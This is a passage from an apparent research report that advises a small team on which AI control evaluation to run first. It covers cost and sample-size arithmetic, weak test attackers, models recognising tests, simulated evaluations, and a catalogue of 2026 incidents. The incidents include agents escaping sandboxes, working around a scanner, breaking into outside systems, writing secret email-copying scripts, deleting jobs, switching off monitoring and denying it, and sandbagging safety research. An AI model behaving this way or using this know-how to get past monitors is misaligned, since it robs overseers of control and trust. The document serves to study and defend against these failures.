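The times and the entries for tasks and help are rough estimates. Only the running costs come from published figures, which are for other kinds of test. *Buildrix* (2026), which tests agents on building engineering, reports an average of $0.58 a run. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), agents have up to eight hours to build other agents, and 53 runs cost roughly $3,000 at list prices for Claude Opus 5, or about $57 each. The monitor's fees would be extra.

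Experiments that train models also need chips. *RSI Control* (2026), a study of sabotage in AI research, gives each training run one H100 chip for five hours. At $2 an hour, a hundred such runs would cost $1,000. These sums are small enough that the dispute over the team's share of computing power hardly affects the choice of first threat.

Low published prices for environments and tasks can be misleading. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports a cost of $19.66 per software environment, but the project made about 45,000 of them and cost more than $1.47 million in total. *EnactToM* (2026) reports $1 to $10 per usable machine-made task, with about thirteen attempts per task kept.

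Control tasks are hard to mass-produce. In *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* (2025), Shlegeris writes that building the test setting is a substantial part of the difficulty, and that AI systems struggle to make settings complicated enough. The definition of harm has to be objective, because an attacker told to insert "a security vulnerability" will look for the weakest one that counts.

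Honest tasks should also need the same permissions as the attack. If no honest task in the weights test sends out a large file, a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging every large transfer. That monitor could be useless on a system where engineers move large files all day.

A script can check whether a file arrived or whether an agent is missing from a register. Judging an agent's behaviour takes longer because automatic graders can raise false alarms, as they did in UK AISI's tests, so people have to check them. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings where Claude models did the scoring. In the research test, a script can check which monitor the agent recommended, but reviewers have to read the reports. A hundred reports would take 150 hours at the 90 minutes that Shenoy and colleagues allowed for each audit.

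Published accounts include little detail about how much help evaluators need from a company's staff. A METR researcher's exercise in attacking Anthropic's monitoring took three weeks. METR's review of the February risk report also took about three weeks, and METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points. Anthropic cooperated with that review, which mostly concerned documents, so a small team without management's backing could wait longer for answers.

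### Using records instead of a replica

A ready-made test setting would save most of the building work. *LinuxArena* offers ten public software environments, with 906 ordinary tasks and 92 harmful side tasks. But results from someone else's setting may not apply to the company's systems. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* warns that control evaluations depend heavily on the particular attacks and safeguards. For example, a company worried about code hidden in one type of file needs test tasks that involve that type of file.

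Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, propose using the company's records. They note that a working replica can be expensive or infeasible, while records of what agents did are usually available. Their method works like this:

1. An agent gets an ordinary task and a harmful one, and issues commands as usual. None of the commands runs.
2. A second model reads the code and a record of an honest agent doing the same ordinary task. It then writes the response that the real system would probably have given to each command.
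3. A monitor reviews the finished session, and another model estimates whether the attack would have worked.

To check the method, they treated LinuxArena as if it were the company's own system. They forecast how well five monitors would protect it, once from simulated attacks and once from 1,000 real attacks in a separate test setting called BashArena. They then had agents carry out attacks in LinuxArena. The forecasts from simulated attacks were typically off by 3.6 percentage points, and those from BashArena by 10.1. About fifty simulated attacks were enough to produce a more accurate forecast than the BashArena attacks did.

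Simulation could help a small team a lot with code sabotage, where the records are good. It is less promising for unauthorized deployments, because success may depend on permissions and the state of other machines, and simulating these often requires guesswork. Even in LinuxArena, five of the 92 harmful tasks accounted for about half of the squared error in predicted success rates. Olmo and colleagues also tried the simulator on records of Redwood's own agents, but those records contained only honest work, so they couldn't check its forecasts of attacks there.

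### What a hundred attempts can establish

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at sabotage and the monitor misses 20. The measured miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. (If many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) That is precise enough for most decisions, since a company that finds even a 13% miss rate unacceptable can act without more testing.

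If the monitor misses none of the 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The bound is the rate $m$ at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-m)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 0.03$$

Very small tests can support only very loose claims. After ten attempts with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. In April, Anthropic tested the filter that screens its monitor's alarms by putting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's worth of real traffic. The filter surfaced four. The interval for its detection rate runs from about 38% to 96%, so the test can't distinguish a poor filter from an excellent one.

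These intervals assume that each attempt is independent. If the team has only twenty tasks and runs each five times, it has 100 attempts but less than 100 attempts' worth of information, because an attack that works once on a task will probably work there again. With $n$ attempts, $r$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

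Attempts on the same task can be highly correlated. In the LinuxArena experiments, 25.5% of attacks succeeded overall, and the success rates of individual tasks had a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.66 (0.355² divided by 0.255 × 0.745). If a monitor's misses cluster by task as strongly, 100 attempts on twenty tasks give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval around a 20% miss rate widens to roughly 9% to 38%.

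A team should therefore use as many different tasks as it can before it repeats any. This favours code sabotage, where tasks can come from a list of past changes, over safety research, where each new task requires another finished experiment. Extra attempts can't correct for an unrealistic setting. With 100 independent attempts, the standard error of a 20% miss rate is 4 points, while the BashArena forecasts of safety were typically off by 10 points.

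### Detecting a small loss of quality

An agent that holds back effort is much harder to measure. Suppose honest agents succeed at a kind of research task 60% of the time, and agents that are secretly holding back succeed 50% of the time. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't. The number of runs it needs in each group is approximately

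$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.6(0.4)+0.5(0.5)\big]}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The two groups together need 770 runs. If an expert takes an hour to judge each run, judging them all would take about 19 working weeks. The agents would cost between about $450 and $44,000 at the prices above, so for most companies the expert's time is the main obstacle.

The number of runs needed falls quickly as the difference grows. To tell 60% from 20%, the team needs about 20 runs in each group. In the invented example of reversed research results, wrong recommendations got through in 10% of honest runs and 35% of sabotaged ones. The team would need about 40 runs in each group to detect that difference. The 20 in each group used in the example would be enough for a first look but could easily miss a real difference of that size.

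A small team can save expert time by choosing tasks that a script can score, such as mathematics problems, but a high score on those tasks doesn't rule out low effort in research. The team should leave the threat of low effort for later, unless its company already has experts who grade large amounts of agent work for other reasons.

### The same miss rate in different threats

What a 20% miss rate means depends on how many attempts the threat needs, as in the earlier twenty-action calculation. If the monitor misses each of $k$ attempts independently with probability $m$, the chance that it catches at least one is

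$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1-m^k$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, the chance of a catch is 99.2%. For harm done in a single action, such as sending out the weights in one transfer, it is 80%. Uncertainty in the miss rate also matters more for a single action. If the miss rate is anywhere from 13% to 29%, the chance of a catch ranges from 71% to 87% for one attempt but stays above 97% for three.

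The calculation overstates the chance of a catch when misses are correlated. Suppose the monitor always catches four kinds of attack and never catches a fifth. If the team tests each kind equally often, it measures a 20% miss rate. If a model picks one kind at random and uses it three times, the chance of a catch is 80%, not the 99.2% given by the formula. If the model knows which kind works, the chance of a catch is zero. The formula is useful only if the miss rates for different kinds of attack are similar.

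The team also cannot be sure how many attempts a model would make. Anthropic expects several, and in April it supported this with a calculation. If a model decides separately at each of many opportunities whether to attack, at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there is still about a 63% chance that it attacks either never or at least twice.

The figure is correct but less reassuring than it seems. It combines a 37% chance of no attack with a 26% chance of two or more. When the model attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to choose its rate so precisely, but if it attacks less often, single attacks make up an even larger share of those cases. The team should always report the result for one attempt alongside any result for several attempts.

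### Weak test attackers

A low miss rate may only mean that the attacker was poor. Anthropic's April update gives a striking example, because several attackers faced the same monitor:

| Attacker | Result for the monitor in use in April |
|---|---|
| A model generating its own attacks | Flagged 14 out of 15 |
| A METR researcher, medium effort | Flagged about 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| The same researcher's best strategy | Flagged almost none |

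A team that had used only the model's attacks might have concluded that the monitor was excellent. That could be a fair estimate for the models of the time, which Anthropic thinks would not reliably exploit the monitor's weaknesses. It would be inaccurate for a later model that found the researcher's best strategy on its own.

The attacker's skill also affects what happens after a miss. Olmo and colleagues define safety as the chance of detecting an attack before one succeeds unnoticed:

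$$\text{safety} = \frac{P(\text{detected})}{P(\text{detected}) + P(\text{undetected and successful})}$$

If the monitor catches 80 of 100 attempts and 5 of the other 20 do the intended harm, safety is 80/85, or 94%. If a better attacker succeeds in 15 of those 20, safety falls to 84%, although the miss rate hasn't changed. The team should first run the attacker with no monitor to see how often it can do the harm, because an attacker that rarely succeeds even then isn't a useful test.

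Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. According to METR's review, the model did poorly at this, but Anthropic thought the test had failed to bring out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the result.

Improving the attacker takes time that a small team could spend on more runs. The first hundred runs are usually worth having, but after that a week of work on the attacker will probably teach the team more than another hundred runs with the same attacker. The team should develop its attacks on some tasks and keep others for the final count, so that the result doesn't only reflect tuning to familiar tasks. It should also publish how many hours it spent developing attacks, because a 5% miss rate after two days of development is much weaker evidence than 5% after two months.

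### Models that recognise a test

METR warned that a model may behave better in a honeypot than at work if it recognises the test. When Souly and colleagues made their simulated research settings more realistic, the models showed fewer unprompted signs of suspecting a test. But when asked, the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the scenarios were more sensitive than ordinary work. UK AISI had the same problem with every model it tested in its later round.

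Anthropic tried to measure how much recognising a test affects Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to that recognition. Some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic relies more on records of real internal use, where there is no test to recognise, though it admits that ordinary work may never produce the unusual situations in which a model would misbehave.

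Control evaluations avoid most of this difficulty because the testers tell the model to attack. A commenter on Shlegeris's post about test settings points out that it then doesn't matter whether the model recognises the test. For the same reason, Olmo and colleagues don't need their simulator to fool the agent.

A model could attack badly on purpose so that its company trusts weak safeguards, and the monitor's miss rate would be low even if the monitor were poor. The team can check for this by having a person, or a model from a different developer, attempt some of the same tasks. If either does much better than the company's own model, the team shouldn't accept that model's result as a measure of the safeguards.

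### What would settle the dispute over cost

Code sabotage and a single reversed research result seem to take the least work to test, but that judgement depends on estimates of people's time. Companies could replace those estimates with actual figures by publishing how much time their finished evaluations took. The most useful account would give the hours spent on each of the five kinds of work, the number of different tasks, the time spent improving the attacker, and the hours that other teams contributed.

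METR and Redwood spent about six person-weeks on the pilot at OpenAI. If OpenAI published how many hours its own staff spent helping them, other teams could much better estimate how much staff time it takes to give evaluators access. If a company then tested weight exfiltration or unauthorized deployments in six person-weeks, including its own staff's time, the time required would no longer be a strong reason to start with code.

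A company that already has a replica of its infrastructure could also test whether records are a good enough substitute for it. It could use records alone to forecast the results of fifty attempts to start an unauthorized deployment, then run the same fifty attempts in the replica. If the forecasts were as accurate as they were for LinuxArena, a small team could use records to test the threat without building the most expensive environment in the table.

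## Which threats match what agents do inside AI companies

A cheap and precise test is of little use if the company's agents cannot cause the harm it measures. AI companies now give their agents enough access to make most of the four threats possible. But most of the incidents they disclosed in 2026 were of a different kind, in which an agent exceeded its authority to finish a task and nobody found a plan to harm the company. This is a reason to consider testing for such overreach first.

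### How much AI companies use their own models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code.

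These percentages can't be compared directly, because one company counts merged code and the other counts new code. They also don't measure how important the code is. An agent that writes 80% of a company's software might write nearly all of its dashboards and very little of its login system.

Companies also use models they haven't released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic test in which models must find the root cause of problems that its staff once solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff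 would score about 85%.

AI has significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but the company doesn't think it has doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). OpenAI also uses its newest models internally. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

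Access matters more than any of these percentages when choosing a threat. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier, the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026, they called that level of access "routine".

### Listing a company's agents and their access

A team can't assume that its own company gives agents the same access as Anthropic does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a way to find out. They wrote their framework for policymakers worried about losing control of AI, but a small team can apply it to one company. It has three parts:

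- **Deployment context** is what the agent is for and the environment it works in. The team asks whether the setting is high-stakes, which Stix and colleagues think AI research and development is, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that let the agent affect the world, such as a network connection or a tool for starting programs. For each one, the team asks whether the task needs it and what else the agent could do with it.
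- **Permissions** are what the company authorizes the agent to do with its affordances. The team asks whether the agent has more authority than its task requires, and what people lose in oversight when they let it act without asking.

If an agent's machine can connect to the server that stores the weights, the agent has an affordance, but it lacks permission if the company forbids it to open the weights file. Overreach becomes possible wherever an agent can do more than the company allows.

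The inventory of running agents described earlier gives the team a place to start. Suppose it found 400 agents, which the team sorts into four groups:

| Agents | Work | Affordances | Permissions | Threat they could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | Writing internal software | Edit code and run tests | Propose changes, which another model reviews | Code sabotage |
| 100 | Running training experiments | Start jobs and other agents on shared machines | Use up to 50 chips without asking | Unauthorized deployment |
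| 30 | Running safety experiments | Read the data and write the report | Choose which cases to include | Sabotage of safety research |
| 10 | Maintaining the servers that run models | Connect to machines that hold weights | Open files there only with a person's approval | Weight exfiltration |

The team shouldn't simply choose the largest group, because one of the ten server agents could be enough to lose the weights. It should first check whether the approval rule works. If software enforces the rule and people read the requests, the team can test exfiltration later. If the rule is only a line in the agents' instructions, those ten agents may be the most dangerous in the company.

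Knowledge can also be a form of access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that official definitions of an insider can take into account someone's special understanding of an organisation. An agent that maintains the monitor may know which activity the monitor ignores, even if the agent has no permission to change the monitor. The team should therefore record what each group of agents can read as well as what it can change.

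The list contains only the affordances that people know about. In several of the incidents below, agents found openings that their company had missed.

### Incidents in evaluations

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work by itself for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had it work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. But the benchmark's instructions were to post results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, where earlier models had given up.

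OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did little harm because the submission contained only a better training method. If the model had posted something dangerous, closing the page would not have stopped it from spreading either.

On another task, the same model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so it worked around the scanner. It told the user what it was doing and wrote the same in its reasoning.

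The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, was much more serious. OpenAI mainly blames an unreleased research model, one of several that were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

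Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests or move around more freely, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). This is the closest public case to an unauthorized internal deployment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a November talk that escaped agents took over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's own summary is more limited, and Russell's remark isn't proof that the severe version of the threat has happened.

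Anthropic's models entered real systems too, during tests in which they had internet access by mistake. Hindustan Times lists four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September:

- An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It took data about the firm's users and erased some records.
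- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then stopped.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress quotes the company's account of the Mythos 5 case, in which the model realised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds the same pattern in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, in which a model kept pursuing its goal after its reasoning had identified a problem. Claude's instructions had also said there was no internet access and set no limits on which systems it could enter, so the people who designed the test are partly to blame.

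Outside testers found similar behaviour. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### Incidents in training runs

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported that month. This was apparently another case of an agent looking for help it wasn't allowed to have.

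*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case from 17 October that is harder to explain. OpenAI asked an internal research model to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the agent replaced its record of the session with a summary, as agents do when their context window fills up. The summary was accurate, but the agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address.

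The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). Secretly copying email had nothing to do with the assigned task, so this wasn't ordinary overreach, but there is no evidence of a lasting plan against the company.

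### Incidents in ordinary work

Evaluations and training runs are part of a company's internal use, and there is much more public evidence about them than about a coding agent's everyday work. But they are poor guides to that work. In a cybersecurity test, the model's task is to break into something, often with some of its safeguards switched off. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and OpenAI lists reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) as "a common problem in training and evaluations".

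In the clearest case, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, unmonitored agents were running on machines with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

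The same risk report describes an agent holding back on safety research. Anthropic's researchers wanted to find and study new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and the researchers discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's discomfort with the task was understandable and that Claude should have been free to refuse openly, but he accepts that this technically counts as sandbagging on safety research.

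In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had switched off safety monitoring during routine coding tasks. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one agent denied doing so and that the reason is still unknown. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in the first case, GPT Sol 6.1 disabled automatic alerts.

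OpenAI saw some smaller examples when it replayed earlier internal sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. In one replay, the model found that a resource was missing and began exploring its owner's other machines. It also tried, for no good reason, to enter other employees' machines, but failed. In another replay, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged both incidents to be low-severity.

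### Which threat each incident bears on

The table sorts the main incidents by setting, the agent's apparent goal, and the threat each most resembles.

| Incident | Setting | Apparent aim | Nearest threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts results publicly | Evaluation | Finish the task | Weight exfiltration, because data left the company |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face and tamper with OpenAI's systems | Evaluation | Score well, partly by gaining freedom to move around | Unauthorized deployment |
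| Anthropic models enter outside systems | Evaluation | Finish the task | None |
| OpenAI agent questions an outside chatbot | Training | Probably get help with the task | Weight exfiltration, because it got past network limits |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email | Training | Unknown | Code sabotage |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agents delete jobs | Ordinary work | Probably finish the task | Unauthorized deployment |
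| Claude avoids part of a safety project | Ordinary work | Avoid work it objected to | Sabotage of safety research |
| OpenAI agents switch off monitoring | Ordinary work | Unknown | Unauthorized deployment |

Some of these matches are loose. The email scripts count as code sabotage only in that an agent wrote software with a harmful hidden function, and nobody had asked for the software. The two cases next to weight exfiltration show that agents can get past network limits, but neither agent tried to take a model's weights.

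In the ordinary-work cases, agents ran outside monitoring twice and held back on safety research once. Three cases from two companies are too few to rank the threats, and code sabotage could easily be more common but harder to notice. If a team had to choose from these cases alone, unauthorized deployment would come first, which also fits METR's conclusion that small deployments were plausible.

None of the eight cases is confirmed as deliberate subversion, in which an agent knowingly works against its developer to pursue its own goal. The agent that denied switching off monitoring comes closest. Its denial is evidence of deception, but an agent might also deny a mistake to make its work look finished. METR found that agents routinely deceive in this way on hard tasks.

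### Testing overreach first

A team could reasonably conclude that its first evaluation should test what agents already do. People usually describe the four standard threats as deliberate acts, in which an agent plants a fault, hides a copy of itself, steals its weights or spoils an experiment. A team that starts with one of these uses its only evaluation on behaviour that no company has publicly confirmed in ordinary work. However, agents that were only trying to finish a task have broken into other organisations and deleted records.

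Mowshowitz similarly criticizes Anthropic's eight pathways for concentrating on intentional harm and leaving out harm that an agent causes while pursuing something else. He finds the villainy that many of them require "cartoonish" compared with what happened at OpenAI, though he admits that history's worst villains have often behaved cartoonishly too. Most of the harm he sees in the OpenAI case was incidental, including damage to the process that trains new models. An agent that corrupts training while pursuing a score can harm safety research as much as one that deliberately alters the research results.

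He also mentions an example from Nate Soares, in which an AI carelessly starts many subagents. The first agent has no harmful goal, but the company may still end up with agents that do. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes such carelessness, so a team that adopts that definition could miss this threat.

Security staff already consider unintentional harm when they assess the risk from people. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US government definitions of insider risk cover harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who carelessly exposes secrets is an insider risk, and a security programme designed only to catch spies would miss that employee. The same reasoning suggests that a company's defences against its agents should work whatever the agents intend.

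A test of overreach would also be easier to justify to managers, because they can read about incidents at their competitors or in their own records. Anthropic's monitors already look for severe violations of what the user wanted, so the team would be testing something its company may already claim to detect.

OpenAI's replays show how such a test could work. The team collects sessions in which an agent exceeded its authority, rebuilds the situation in a closed environment, and checks whether the monitor catches the agent this time. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and that everything the new ones missed was low severity. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because OpenAI used only a small set of situations and an agent doesn't always misbehave again in a replay.

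Replaying last month's incidents could also lead a company to patch one problem after another while its models get better at escaping. Mowshowitz objects to this approach in his discussion of OpenAI's long-running model, where he calls the circumvention of instructions "the most classic alignment failure of all".

### What the incident record leaves out

Overreach is easier to notice than deliberate subversion. An agent that is only trying to finish its task has little reason to hide what it does. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, wrote that it was working around the scanner. But an agent trying to deceive the company will try to avoid leaving unusual traces, so public records will undercount covert cases even if they are common.

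Suppose agents at one company overreach fifty times in a year and deliberately sabotage something ten times. If people notice 80% of the overreach and 5% of the sabotage, they will see about forty cases of overreach and probably no more than one of sabotage. On average, overreach will look eighty times as common as sabotage when it is actually five times as common.

Companies have been slow to notice even agents that weren't hiding. The letter from Casar's office says the earliest breach Anthropic had described went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of the traffic in which all the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating happened, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. OpenAI staff saw misaligned agent activity in late May but failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. The intrusion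 at Hugging Face followed in July.

The available counts of incidents also differ enormously:

| Who counted | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company | 59 | Publicly reported harmful actions by agents, July 2025 to September 2026 |
| The state of California, in a lawsuit | 80 | Alleged "loss of control" incidents at OpenAI |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank | 11.3 a day | Reported loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August 2026 |

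The think tank's rate is about 340 incidents a month, nearly six times what Manifold counted in over a year. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the California figure, an allegation no court has tested. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold's list, in which companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident and fully explained the root cause in only 24% of cases. A team can use such records to learn what has happened, but not to estimate how often incidents occur.

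OpenAI has begun to disclose incidents more regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six reports under a new framework. The reports on disabled monitoring and the email scripts came later. More disclosures could make OpenAI's agents look worse than those of a company that publishes nothing.

Covert behaviour may also be getting harder to detect. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to its scoring process during training, in 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview. A model that earns a better score when its reasoning looks good may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Mowshowitz reports that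 Anthropic believes the exposure substantially reduced how well monitors can use Mythos Preview's reasoning.

None of this is evidence that covert sabotage has happened, and a lack of evidence can't count in favour of a hidden threat, or a team could justify testing for anything. How much a clean record means depends on how likely the company would be to catch a covert attempt. If its monitors catch 5% of attempts, ten independent attempts would all go unnoticed about 60% of the time, so the company learns very little from a clean record. If they catch half, the chance is about 0.1%, and a clean record is strong evidence that there weren't ten attempts. A control evaluation against a deliberate saboteur can estimate the share they catch. The best reply to the case for testing overreach first is that the company can't properly interpret its incident record without that estimate.

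Apollo Research, an outside organization, is working on the same problem. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If the second claim proves weak, the first will be much less reassuring.

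### One setting for both kinds of agent

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because each of the four threats has a version without malice:

| Threat | Deliberate version | Overreach version |
|---|---|---|
| Code sabotage | Plants a security hole for a later model | Removes a security check so that the software passes its tests |
| Unauthorized deployment | Starts a hidden copy of itself | Starts extra agents outside the monitor to finish sooner |
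| Weight exfiltration | Copies the weights out so that it can escape | Moves the file to an outside server because the internal one is full |
| Sabotage of safety research | Reverses a result to protect a later model | Drops awkward cases so that the experiment looks finished |

An agent can do the same damage by pursuing its task too hard as by sabotaging on purpose, so a team can build one environment and run it with two sets of instructions. To test the threat of an agent switching off monitoring, for example, the team gives two groups of agents the same slow program to speed up, in a closed environment where the monitor causes part of the slowdown. It tells the first group to put speed above everything else, and the second to disable the monitor without anyone noticing. In both groups, it counts only the runs in which the agent disabled the monitor, and records whether the people on duty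 found out within an hour.

People might notice 36 of 40 cases in the first group, where the agent is in a hurry, and 18 of 40 in the second, where it is a deliberate saboteur. If the team tested only the first group, it would report a miss rate of 10%, even though the rate for a deliberate saboteur is 55%. Managers might dismiss results from the second group alone as a story about a scheming machine. Including the first group shows them that the same safeguard also fails, though less often, when an agent is just in a hurry.

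The second group takes little extra work, since the environment and the scoring are the same. But telling agents to put speed above everything else doesn't show how often they would switch off the monitor without such pressure. To measure that, the team needs either a third group given only the ordinary request or the company's own records. OpenAI similarly warned on 3 December that the results of adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for a model's failures, don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

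## Which results could change a lab's policy

A control evaluation is most likely to change a company's policy when its result contradicts something the company has claimed and suggests a fix that one manager can approve. In 2026, incidents and outside testers' findings changed what AI companies did, sometimes within days. None of the best-known changes came from a small internal team's evaluation, though companies seldom announce the minor fixes that such a team would usually prompt.

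### How a result reaches a decision

Suppose a team finds that its company's monitor misses 40% of the faults that agents plant in the register of running agents. The engineer who owns the register can respond fastest. Perhaps by the end of the week, she can require a person to approve every change an agent makes to it, and only a few colleagues will notice.

Senior managers decide whether to release a model or let staff use it widely. They may make that decision only once per model, so the team's result must be ready in time and concern either that model or the safeguards it will run under. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, tests before the release of Mythos 5 found a large gain in offensive cyber skills. Anthropic held the model back from general release until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, which has the same weights. That finding concerned harm to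 outsiders, which is a more obvious reason to delay a product than a weakness in an internal monitor.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August edition covered events up to 15 July, a month before it came out, and later results would normally have had to wait for the next edition. Serious findings can still be included after the cutoff. For example, UK AISI ran the tests that most affected the August rating between 25 and 28 July.

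The company's lawyers decide what goes into a legal filing, and a small team will probably have little say in it. But managers may find a result harder to ignore if it is relevant to something the company has told a regulator.

### What the laws require on internal use

In their April 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues compare the rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

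The two American laws have nearly identical text. A developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must report on internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

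The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess risks from development and use, but doesn't specify whether internal use counts. The code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, is clearer about internal use. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". They must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

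Here is one reading of how these texts cover the four threats:

| Threat | SB 53 and RAISE | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Code sabotage | Implied if the fault weakens oversight | Covered by "sabotage", without mention of code |
| Unauthorized internal deployment | Implied most directly, because the agents escape oversight | Implied at most |
| Weight exfiltration | Implied if the model gets past oversight to do it | Named |
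| Sabotage of safety research | Implied if the company relies on the research for oversight | Covered by "sabotage", without mention of research |

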